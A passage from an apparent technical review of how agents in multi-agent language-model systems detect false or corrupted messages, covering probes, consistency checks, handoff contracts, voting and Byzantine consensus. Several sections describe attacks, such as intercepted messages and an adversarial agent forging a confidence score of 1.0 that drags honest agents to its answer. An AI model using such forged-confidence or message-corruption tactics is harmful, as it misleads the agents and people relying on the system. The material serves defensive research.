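A-Trust's flags are not always stronger evidence than the prompted verdict's, though. On one set of physics questions, with the agents in a chain, A-Trust flagged 84.3% of intercepted messages and 7.1% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 12, compared with about 6 for the prompted verdict. On general-knowledge questions with all the agents connected, A-Trust's ratio was again about 12, but the prompted verdict's was 16. The prompted verdict caught fewer attacks than A-Trust in that test and raised fewer false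 alarms.

He and colleagues infer that a model's attention shows distrust that is absent from its answers. Their first comparison can't establish this because it compares the attention of Llama-3.1-8B with the verdicts of a different model, GPT-4o. When A-Trust's score for factual accuracy is uncertain, it consults Gemini 2.0 Flash with access to Google Search, so it doesn't judge every message without a reference. The corrupted messages were deliberate attacks, so they may be easier to spot than accidental errors. The paper reports that A-Trust lowers accuracy on clean tasks by less than 2%, but the tables show errors rising by up to 4.1 points, on programming tasks.

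Researchers who work with activations usually train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) studies models of one to eight billion parameters. It computes the average difference between a model's internal states on right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then scores a new answer by its position along the direction of that difference. This score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability that the model assigned to the answer's text.

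A direction learned on science questions carried over to similar exam subjects but not to TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests common misconceptions. The work now has a much more cautious title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) takes a related approach to single claims. It pairs each claim once with the answer "true" and once with "false", then compares the internal states so that the effects of topic and length cancel out.

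A receiver needs a probe that works on text it didn't write, and the evidence for this is encouraging. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's output detected invented names and other entities in other models' text almost as well, usually within 0.02–0.04 AUROC. Probes transfer less well to new tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that such detectors fail to carry over even between similar question-answering datasets, and that elaborate methods have no clear advantage over simple ones. A team would therefore need to retest its probe whenever the agents' task changes.

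Simpler signals may work as well as probes. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), confidence measures taken from a model's output detected errors better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. The probes' only advantage was that they could give a warning before the model had written anything, which is useful to a sender but not to a receiver, whose message has already arrived.

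*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reads the internal state of the agent that wrote each answer and gives more weight to agents whose state suggests confidence. With one sound agent and six faulty ones, all connected to each other, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14% to 100%. The tests used only ten questions per task, selected because strong models get them right and weak ones get them wrong. Few receivers could read a sender's internal state, and none could if the sender runs behind a commercial interface.

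Detection works better when the model reading the message also has the source document. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had small open models read other models' answers alongside the source. Their detector reached an AUC of 0.81–0.84 on a familiar dataset and 0.73–0.77 on an unfamiliar one. Results hardly changed as the reading model's size varied from half a billion to nine billion parameters. By one measure, more than 88% of the detector's decision weight came from how the reading model distributed its attention over the source, so a receiver that has only the message can't use that signal.

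## Consistency tests on what one sender says

Consistency tests compare a sender's statements with one another, so they can catch errors that look ordinary. For example, a receiver that knows nothing about a company can still detect when three figures about it cannot all be right. The tests miss any false statement that fits everything else the sender says.

### Relations inside the message

Suppose a company took in 80 million dollars last month, spent 60 million and made a profit of 20 million. A sender reports revenue of 80, costs of 68 and a profit of 20. The plausibility rule in the earlier example flags costs below 42 or above 78, so it doesn't flag 68. But profit is revenue minus costs, and 80 − 68 is 12, not 20, so at least one figure is wrong.

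The receiver needs only the message and a list of relations that must hold in it to run this test. For example, parts must add up to their total, and a growth rate must match the starting and ending values. A model can extract the figures with their units and periods, and ordinary code can do the arithmetic.

Suppose a message reports revenue of 80, costs of 68 and a profit of 20. These figures are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one is false. Costs of 60 would make them agree, as would revenue of 88 or a profit of 12. A second relation helps narrow down which figure is wrong. If the message also lists wages of 35 and other costs of 25, the 68 breaks both sums, and changing it alone to 60 corrects both.

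Figures in an uncorrupted message can still appear inconsistent. If the sender rounds each figure to the nearest million, the parts may add up to one million more or less than the stated total. "Profit" may also mean profit before tax in one line and after tax in the next. A receiver that doesn't allow for these differences will reject uncorrupted messages.

A bigger problem is that the message passes the test if the sender also changes profit to 12. This can happen unintentionally, because a sender that misreads costs as 68 will then compute a profit of 12. In the financial pipeline that Singh and Pawar tested, the analyst likewise computed ratios from figures that were already false, so the ratios agreed with those figures. The test works better on numbers that the sender copied separately from a source than on numbers it derived from one another.

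### Agreement with earlier messages

If a sender reports a month's costs as 60 on Monday and 68 on Thursday, a receiver that kept Monday's message can detect the contradiction. A simple lookup is enough to compare labeled numbers, but claims in prose are harder to check, partly because three statements can conflict even when any two of them agree.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses logic to find such conflicts. A model translates each new answer into a logical formula. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests the new formula alongside the given facts and all earlier answers. If they conflict, the solver picks out a smaller set of formulas that conflict on their own, and the model gets a few attempts to repair the conflict.

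The test set contained 390 case files on topics such as scheduling and access rights, each with five to eight linked questions. The method raised the share of question sets without a contradiction from 56% to 94%. But accuracy on the individual questions changed little, and was sometimes slightly lower than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

The repair rule may be part of the reason. It tries to change the newest answer first and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails, so it can change a correct later answer to match a false earlier one. A receiver has no reason to prefer Monday's 60 just because it came first, since Thursday's figure might have been a correction.

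True statements can also conflict when the facts change. Late invoices can raise a month's costs, and a candidate can pass a clearance check in March and fail one in April. Each stored claim therefore needs the period it describes and the date it was reported. Consistency tests can also miss errors when the model answers "unknown", because that answer conflicts with nothing. However, Salla and colleagues report that such answers stayed at 17–19% of the total and do not explain the improvement. A sender that can still see its earlier message may also agree with it simply by copying it.

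### Asking the sender again

When the receiver can reply, it can ask the sender questions to get more statements to compare. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates methods that repeat the same question, with some randomness in how the model answers, from methods that reword it. Repetition can expose a guess, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers. Rewording can also expose an answer that depends on the question's exact wording.

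The receiver can also ask for something that follows from the claim, such as the share of revenue that went on costs. The sender will answer 75% if it goes back to the accounts, which doesn't fit with 68 out of 80, but it will answer 85% and pass if it works from its own message. The follow-up is therefore more useful if a fresh copy of the sender answers it, with access to the accounts but not to the first message.

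In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) borrowed a fuller version of this method from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. They tested persona agents, models that play a particular person, for example in a simulated survey. A questioning model asks 10 standard questions, then 40 that build on the agent's earlier answers, and then repeats the standard questions. In the paper's illustration, a supposed Berkeley professor gives two birth years, claims two children in one answer and none in another, and claims to work both full-time and part-time. None of the eight groups of agents matched 63 human participants on the overall score, which also covers facts checked on the web.

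An agent could avoid contradictions by saying very little, so PICON scores internal consistency as

2cn / (c + n),

where c is the share of questions that the agent answers with some substance and n is the share of its answers that contradict nothing earlier. An agent that dodges half the questions and never contradicts itself scores 0.67 instead of 1. A receiver should also record "no answer" separately from "consistent answer". Persona agents have invented lives and often no records to consult, however, so they may contradict themselves more readily than a sender with a database would.

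### Recomputing what is cheap to check

Some results take far more work to produce than to check. Multiplying two large primes, for example, is much easier than finding them from their product. Computer scientists often illustrate this with Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 method for checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers.

Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check tests a claimed product C without computing AB. The receiver picks a random vector t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, then A by the result, and compares the outcome with Ct. If C is correct, the two always match.

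Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

The last entry of C should be 50. Multiplying B by the vector (1, 1) gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by that result gives (41, 93). But multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (41, 94), which exposes the error. With the vector (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), because the zero removes the column that contains the false entry. Of the four possible vectors of 0s and 1s, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

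A random vector t of zeros and ones misses the error in any wrong product C with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry of D in row j and column k isn't zero. Row j of D times t is then that entry times tₖ, plus a sum that does not depend on tₖ. Whatever the sum is, at most one of the values tₖ = 0 and tₖ = 1 can make the total zero, and the two values are equally likely. The probability that m independent vectors all miss the error is therefore at most (1/2)ᵐ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten vectors.

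*Maverick* (2026), which uses the check to verify the computations inside language models, draws the vector's entries from a much larger set of numbers. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a check with one vector misses an error with probability at most 1/p. In either version, the sender must fix C before it learns the vector. Otherwise, it could design a false C that passes.

Checking saves more work on larger matrices. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers matrices with 20 rows, where direct multiplication takes 15,600 operations and five checks take 11,700. In general, m checks on matrices with n rows take 3m/n times as many operations as direct multiplication. Ten checks on matrices with 1,000 rows take 3% as many operations, while a single check on the two-row example takes more operations than direct multiplication.

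The check keeps its advantage for large matrices even with faster multiplication. The number of operations it needs grows only as n², while the number needed by the fastest known multiplication method grows roughly as n to the power 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI released the 9/4 result in October 2026 and that other researchers have since proved it independently.

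Few messages have such a convenient structure. A random vector mixes many entries, so a single false entry affects half of the possible tests. Spot checks on separate facts are much weaker. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where checking one at random catches a single violation only 1% of the time. A reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random checks to pass before the chance of accepting a bad schedule fell to 5%, so going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

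Freivalds' check also assumes that the receiver has the right A and B. If the sender supplied a false B and multiplied it correctly, every vector would pass, just as 80 − 68 = 12 passes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that when a model's weights are secret, an auditor can't run the check using only a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor needs the weights themselves or another form of proof. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) adds that a system has to tie the check to the exact inputs, or it could verify one product and then use another. A receiving agent is safest if it fetches the inputs itself or takes them from a tool's own record.

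### Contracts at the handoff

A team that knows its workflow can write down in advance the requirements for every message. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes software of the same name that sits between agents and checks each handoff against a stored contract of required fields, permitted values and limits. The check uses ordinary code rather than a language model, so the same message in the same state always gives the same result.

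Checking a message against a contract can catch errors that checking its arithmetic can't. In one demonstration, a pricing agent computes an invoice correctly but applies a 40% discount when the contract allows only 10%. Other rules track a value from message to message, and one caught a product priced at €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 in three marketplaces. Another stopped an insurance payout of €1,310 where the policy terms gave €810.

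Elina, who works for the company behind Maat, tested it on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Elina planted defects in data the agents would treat as authoritative. Across 522 trials, each workflow ran in three modes: without Maat, with Maat only logging problems, and with Maat stopping the run when it found a serious one. A program scored each run on seven points.

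The first version of the paper reported gains in all six workflows. An audit after publication found that three of the scoring programs had given full marks to any run that stopped early, even when nothing was wrong, and Elina withdrew the claim. The corrected results compare runs in which Maat could stop the work with runs without it:

| Workflow | Stops | False alarms | Score change, unexplained stops left out | Score change, unexplained stops counted as failures |
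|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| E-commerce | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

An "unexplained" stop is one that the scoring program could not link to a real defect. Excluding those runs inflates Maat's results, because it removes most of its false alarms. A justified stop also gets full credit even though the workflow delivers nothing, so the gains measure prevented errors rather than finished work.

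Elina read all 94 stops. Maat had caught the planted defect in 45 of them and a real, unplanted defect in 13. One was a proper referral of a case the agent couldn't decide. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms on correct work. Detector precision, the share of flags that point to a real fault, was therefore about 62% in a test with many planted defects. If false alarms came at the same rate in ordinary work with fewer defects, precision would be lower.

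All the false alarms came from faults in the validator. In 22 cases, a component kept state from earlier trials and tightened the checks, and the strictest check missed source information that the agents had supplied. In eight, the validator treated a legitimately empty field, such as "no allergies", as missing work. In four, it compared a correct refusal to pay an insurance claim with the payout for a valid claim. In the last, it read transaction counts as tax rates. Elina has fixed these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but the paper reports no new live runs.

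The contract acts as a small reference, so errors in it become errors in the check. It also covers only what its writers thought to include, so a fluent false statement that breaks no rule will pass. Even where a rule exists, a corrupted message can pass because the rule may be applied to the wrong field.

### Errors that repeat

*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that many factual errors contradict nothing else in a model's output, and that repeated sampling can miss an error that appears in every sample. Several experiments have measured how common such errors are.

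*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further random samples. The researchers counted these errors in nine models of different sizes answering trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated questioning may therefore catch a smaller share of models' errors as they improve.

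The same study tested a detector that measures how much the samples vary in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36–0.54, roughly chance or worse, on self-consistent errors. The low scores were almost guaranteed, because the study selected the self-consistent errors for showing no variation. Asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.53–0.75 compared with 0.67–0.85 on errors that varied. This drop is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

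*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected by putting each question to a model 50 times. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was right in 52% of those cases, while the model's most common answer was right in 48% of all cases, so strong agreement raised the chance of a right answer only slightly. Part of this agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, which reordering the options would disturb. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these questions were hard for it, so the error rate itself won't carry over to current systems.

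Newer models make fewer errors, but many of their errors still repeat when the question is varied. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by varying the finance questions in ten ways, including new wording, translation, reordered options and irrelevant extra text. They scored the agreement among answers to the original question and three variants from 0 to 1, and passed anything at 0.8 or above. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) passed. The share was 48% on the easier of two exams for financial analysts and 83% on free-form calculations from financial tables, which are closer to the figures agents pass to one another.

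The paper also reports that 77.7% of the errors that passed were identical in every version, and that the rate of such errors hardly changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. Both results seem to follow largely from the scoring, though the paper interprets them as signs of a deep-seated failure. If one of four multiple-choice answers differs, the score falls to 0.59, so only unanimous answers can reach 0.8. The multiple-choice sets supplied 942 of the 1,213 errors that passed, which is also 77.7%. The 60% figure doesn't depend on this.

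A more consistent sender may even be worse. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often each of ten models agreed with itself by having it produce something and later judge its own work. For instance, a model would rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then try to answer it. They compared this self-agreement with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. At equal scores on medical exam questions, perfect self-agreement was associated with roughly three times the odds of repeating a mistake, compared with chance-level agreement.

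That link holds between models, but only ten were tested. Within a single model, more self-agreement on a topic did not reliably go with more mistakes on it. Leaving out one of the twelve tests, in which a model had to judge an answer with incomplete reasoning, weakened the link considerably. A general tendency to say yes could also make a model look consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. Still, the result does not support choosing a sender because it agrees with itself.

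### What a contradiction is worth

Consistency proves little, but inconsistency can still be useful evidence of error. The counts from the finance experiment show both:

| Answers | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Passing the test lowers the chance of an error only from 8.7% to 5.8%, while failing it raises the chance to about 34%. The test flags 40% of wrong answers and 7.5% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5.3. Zhang and colleagues report the same contrast as an odds ratio, with the odds of an error 8.2 times as high for inconsistent answers as for consistent ones. The signal was weaker for GPT-4.1 in Ding's study, where the published percentages imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

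Two-thirds of the inconsistent answers in the finance experiment were right, and the model had only got one of the variants of the question wrong. A direct contradiction within a message is stronger evidence of an error, since the two statements can't both be true, but it doesn't show which one is false. In either case, the receiver has reason to check the claim before deciding whether to discard it.

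Nor does a good warning signal automatically lead to better answers. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, separates the two with a short formula. Suppose a system replaces every answer it flags. Let e be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r the chance that a replacement corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The average gain per flagged answer is

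er − (1 − e)h.

When e is 34%, as in the finance experiment, replacements help only if they correct wrong answers at least about twice as often as they make right answers wrong. If the sender tends to repeat its mistakes, r is close to zero and even a perfect detector helps very little.

Sethi tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in a text game about household tasks. At each step, the system asked the model for its next action, asked again in three other wordings, and replaced the action if fewer than half of the new replies matched it. Over 30 tasks, average agreement separated successes from failures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Yet the system succeeded on the same 11 tasks as the model alone. In a longer run of 90 attempts, both succeeded on the same 33, and the system used 4.32 times as many model calls.

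In a later test, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 56 of 60 math problems on its own. That left only four errors to correct, too few for the statistical test, which needed at least six improved answers to detect an effect. The rewording check never replaced an answer. Sethi recommends that researchers count a model's initial errors before running such a comparison and report how often the check replaced an answer.

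## Comparing reports from several agents

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that one model's wrong answers can agree with one another as strongly as its right ones. A second agent can expose a repeated mistake if it works out its own answer and doesn't make the same mistake. The receiver then needs a rule for combining the reports and a rough estimate of how often the agents' mistakes coincide.

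### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to take the answer that most agents give. Suppose three agents read a company's accounts separately and each gets 20% of yes/no claims wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same claim, which has probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

With five such agents, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of claims, and with nine, on 2.0%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters err independently, adding more of them pushes the majority's accuracy toward 100% when each is right more often than wrong, and toward zero when each is wrong more often than right.

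The agents also have to answer before they see each other's replies, because models often switch to their peers' answer, as Qu and colleagues found. And they have to answer the right question. If the question is about Marcus Vance's clearance check for March, three agents that all look up the April check will agree with one another, but their agreement is not evidence about March.

Voting works better when there are many ways to be wrong. Two agents that are both wrong about a yes/no claim always agree, whereas two that misread a cost figure will probably report different figures, so the true one can win with only a few votes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found a large benefit of this kind on competition math. One model wrote twelve solutions to each of 30 problems from the AIME 2024 contest, and its most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems. Liu then had four models from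 different companies solve each problem once and used their majority answer to choose among the same twelve solutions. The chosen solution was right on 56.7% of the problems, which was every problem with a correct solution among the twelve. The four models' majority answer was itself right on 70.0%.

Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, an error that voting cannot detect. This happened on none of the AIME problems, 3.0% of graduate science questions with four options, and 14.3% of questions from a broad exam with ten options. Liu attributes the last figure to multiple choice forcing wrong answers to match, although random guesses match less often among ten options than among four. Faulty marking may also have contributed, since the panel got only 46% of that exam right, which is low for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

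### Agreeing on a value that may be false

Computer scientists have a separate theory for groups with Byzantine members, which may do anything, including sending different messages to different receivers. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), showed that if agents can't sign their messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee agreement when f of them are Byzantine, so it needs at least four members to tolerate one Byzantine agent.

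With three agents, a receiver can't tell which of the other two is lying. Suppose a sender tells agent A that costs were 60 million dollars, and agent B tells A that the sender told it 68 million. Either the sender gave out two figures or B is misreporting. If B is misreporting, A should use the honest sender's 60. A can't tell the two cases apart, so it must use 60 in both. By the same reasoning, B must use 68 whenever the sender tells it 68. So when the sender sent two figures, the two honest receivers end up with different values.

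With a fourth agent, the honest receivers can agree on a value even if one agent is faulty. The three receivers tell one another what the sender told them, and each takes the majority of its three values. If the sender is honest and sends 60, each honest receiver gets 60 from both the sender and the other honest receiver, so 60 is the majority even if the faulty receiver relays a different value. If the sender is faulty and sends 60, 68 and 71, all three receivers end up with the same three values. They then apply the same rule, such as a fixed default when there is no majority, and reach the same result.

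Signatures make the problem easier, because B can show A the signed 68 and prove that the sender sent two different figures. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease show that loyal generals who sign their orders can agree on what a commander ordered however many traitors there are. A group that then decides by majority still needs more honest members than dishonest ones, so it needs at least 2f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones.

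Agreement doesn't make the value true. If the sender misreads the accounts and tells every agent 68, the procedure works as intended and they all hold 68. Lamport and colleagues wanted their generals to avoid bad plans as well as to agree, but they wrote that a bad plan is hard to define and didn't try to define one. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither plan could then be called bad. That may be reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but if honest agents are split between 60 and 68, at least one of those figures is false.

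The theorem also shows only that a suitable procedure exists, and language models don't follow one on their own. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model to agree on any whole number from 0 to 50. The agents agreed in 7 of 10 runs without Byzantine agents and in 1 of 10 with two, although agreement is theoretically possible with up to seven. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports a similar drop with a single Byzantine agent, and weaker agreement in larger groups even without one.

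Anand and Pappas restored agreement in every run or nearly every run with a classical filter, in which each agent discarded the f highest and f lowest proposals before choosing its next number. With at most f Byzantine agents, the remaining proposals lie within the range of the honest ones. The filter worked partly because the Byzantine agents pushed toward 0 and 50, the values it removes. If most honest agents had misread costs as 68, the same filter could discard a correct 60 as an outlier.

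### Scoring messages before using them

Numbers have a highest and a lowest, but answers in words don't. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt the filter by having each receiver rank the messages with scores of its own. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), runs as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
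2. It sends the answer to the agents it has links with, its neighbors.
3. It scores each answer it receives. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently and then judge the proposed answer. Any confidence that the sender states is ignored.
4. Among the answers that score below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It sees the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own. The prompt tells it to prefer high scores but to keep its answer if it believes it is correct.

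Steps 2 to 5 repeat for T rounds. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbors that the designer expects any agent to have.

For example, suppose a receiver scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbors' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With F = 3, it drops the three lowest and keeps the 0.6, even though that is also below its own score. If it had scored its own answer 0.4, it would have dropped only the 0.3 and the 0.2.

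The network needs enough links to still work after this filtering. Lee and colleagues require that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbors outside its group. Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for F up to 3, so the method can allow for three unreliable agents, while the classical theorem permits only two. The results are consistent because the classical procedures don't check whether a message makes sense, and SAC doesn't guarantee agreement.

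Lee and colleagues prove that any answer that survives the filter scores at least as high as the lowest score the receiver gave to a reliable agent. Their proof assumes that the receiver is itself reliable. A faulty receiver that scores its own answer 0.4 could keep a false answer scored 0.5, even if it gave every reliable agent 0.9. The guarantee also depends on how well the receiver judges answers, since it concerns the receiver's scores.

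### Weighting answers by the sender's confidence

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT, which Zheng and colleagues used to let one sound agent correct six faulty ones. CP-WBFT gives more weight to confident agents, in two stages. First, each agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident. Then the group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

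One version asks each agent to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The other uses a probe of the agent's internal state, and this version corrected all six faulty agents. With six weak models and one stronger one, all connected, using the stated confidence raised average accuracy from 70% to 90% on math questions and from 26% to 30% on safety questions. In a tree-shaped network, however, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 20% to 9%.

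The design makes sense for agents that make honest mistakes, since a weak model that reports low confidence can defer to a better one. The faulty agents in these tests were of that kind. They were older or smaller models that did not deliberately give wrong answers or misstate their confidence.

Zheng and colleagues also report that language models exceed the classical limit, because groups did well even when six of the seven agents were "malicious". But in their pilot test on math, average accuracy in the fully connected network was 63% before the agents exchanged anything. Even if the one strong agent was always right, the six "malicious" agents must have been right more than half the time. This result doesn't exceed the theorem's limit, because the theorem covers agents that may send anything at all.

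### Seven agents and a forged confidence score

Lee and colleagues fixed the stated confidence of one of seven agents at 1.0, regardless of what it sent. Four of the others ran on a strong model and two on a weak one. In the last row of the table, three agents were adversaries and none were weak. The figures are the percentages of correct answers in the fully connected network before and after six rounds. The averages include the adversaries.

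| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT, all agents | SAC, all agents | SAC, strong agents | SAC, weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense | GPT-5 | 69.0 → 14.3 | 69.5 → 69.5 | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 |
| 100 math | gpt-4o-mini | 52.7 → 42.3 | 53.7 → 54.1 | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6 → 45.5 | 55.7 → 62.1 | 68 → 72 | 42 → 55 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9 → 0.0 | 61.4 → 58.6 | 74 → 67 | 67 → 72 |
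| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1 → 5.7 | 57.1 → 53.3 | 100 → 93 | none |

CP-WBFT fails here because no honest agent is more confident than 1.0, so every neighbor of the liar adopts the liar's answer. In a fully connected network, that includes every honest agent. On the commonsense questions, the six honest agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to 17%. In a network with fewer links, the overall average fell only to 37.1%.

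SAC prevented that collapse, but the attack was easy for it to resist. The adversary sent a stored answer to a different question, which an agent that solves the problem itself should spot more easily than a plausible wrong answer. The attack also targeted the senders' self-reported scores, which CP-WBFT relies on and SAC ignores. The result therefore shows that a receiver shouldn't rely on senders' scores for their own answers, but it doesn't show how well SAC would resist plausible wrong answers.

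For a strong receiver, SAC mostly limited the harm that messages did. The strong agents gained accuracy only on MATH-500 and finished slightly or clearly below their starting accuracy in the other four tests. GPT-5.6 Sol answered every HMMT problem correctly alone but only 93% after six rounds of messages, so it would have done better to ignore the other agents. The weak agents gained in every test that included them.

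SAC also requires many model calls. Lee and colleagues count n(1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds, because each agent makes one call for its first answer, then one to score and one to revise in every round. Seven agents and six rounds take 7 × 13 = 91 calls per question, compared with 7 for a plain vote. This count assumes that an agent scores all the incoming answers in a single call. But the scoring prompt in the paper's appendix takes one answer at a time, and with separate calls the same test would need about 350 calls per question.

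Fewer rounds might be enough. On MATH-500 with randomly linked agents, the strong agents' accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.6% by the third round and was 71.2% after the sixth. Stopping after three rounds would cut the official count from 91 calls to 49. The main comparison leaves out a majority vote on the agents' first answers, the method that needs the fewest calls, so it doesn't show how much the extra calls improve on that vote.

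### When the receiver is confidently wrong

SAC favors the receiver's existing answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a receiver's answer is that costs were 68, and it scores that answer 0.95. Four of its six neighbors correctly report 60, and it scores each of those reports 0.1. With F = 3, it drops three of the four correct reports and reads the last one with a reliability label of 0.10. Lee and colleagues identify this as a key way the method can fail.

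The scoring prompt may make a model more likely to accept its own wrong answer. A model that checks its answer by solving the problem again can repeat its original mistake and take the match as confirmation. A model that can't answer a question is also poor at recognizing a correct answer from someone else, as Krumdick and colleagues found with judges.

The weak agents in the 100-problem math test seem to have had this trouble. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and received the other agents' answers in every round. After six rounds, they were right on 34% of the problems, while the majority answer of all seven agents was right on 80%. They would have done far better by adopting the majority answer than by scoring each answer. When a message reports a figure from a private database, even a strong model has little to base a score on, and the filter may drop messages almost at random.

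Counting matching reports doesn't require the receiver to know anything about the question, but it fails when the other agents make the same mistake.

### What agreement is worth when errors are correlated

Take two agents that each get 20% of yes/no claims wrong. Score each agent 1 on a claim it gets wrong and 0 on a claim it gets right, and let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of scores. With error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong about the same claim is

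p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both agents are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of claims. Both are right on 64%, so they agree on 68%, and 4/68 = 5.9% of their agreements are wrong. If ρ is 0.25, the second term adds 0.25 × 0.16 = 4 percentage points. Both are then wrong on 8% of claims and right on 68%, so 8/76 = 10.5% of their agreements are wrong.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Agree | Share of agreements that are wrong | Share of one agent's errors that the other exposes |
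|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 5.9% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 10.5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 14.3% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

As the agents' errors become more correlated, the agents agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that their reports are correct. A receiver that sees only the messages might take the growing agreement as a sign that the system is improving.

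Real models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture.

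More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even across companies. Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, which mark two good models wrong for giving the same true answer. The leaderboards date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. Ding found a similar overlap in an exploratory test, where OpenAI and Anthropic models in the two smaller size classes chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

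The overlap also affects any receiver that asks a second model to check the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked their errors as correct when it had made the same ones. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grading model.

### How many votes a panel is worth

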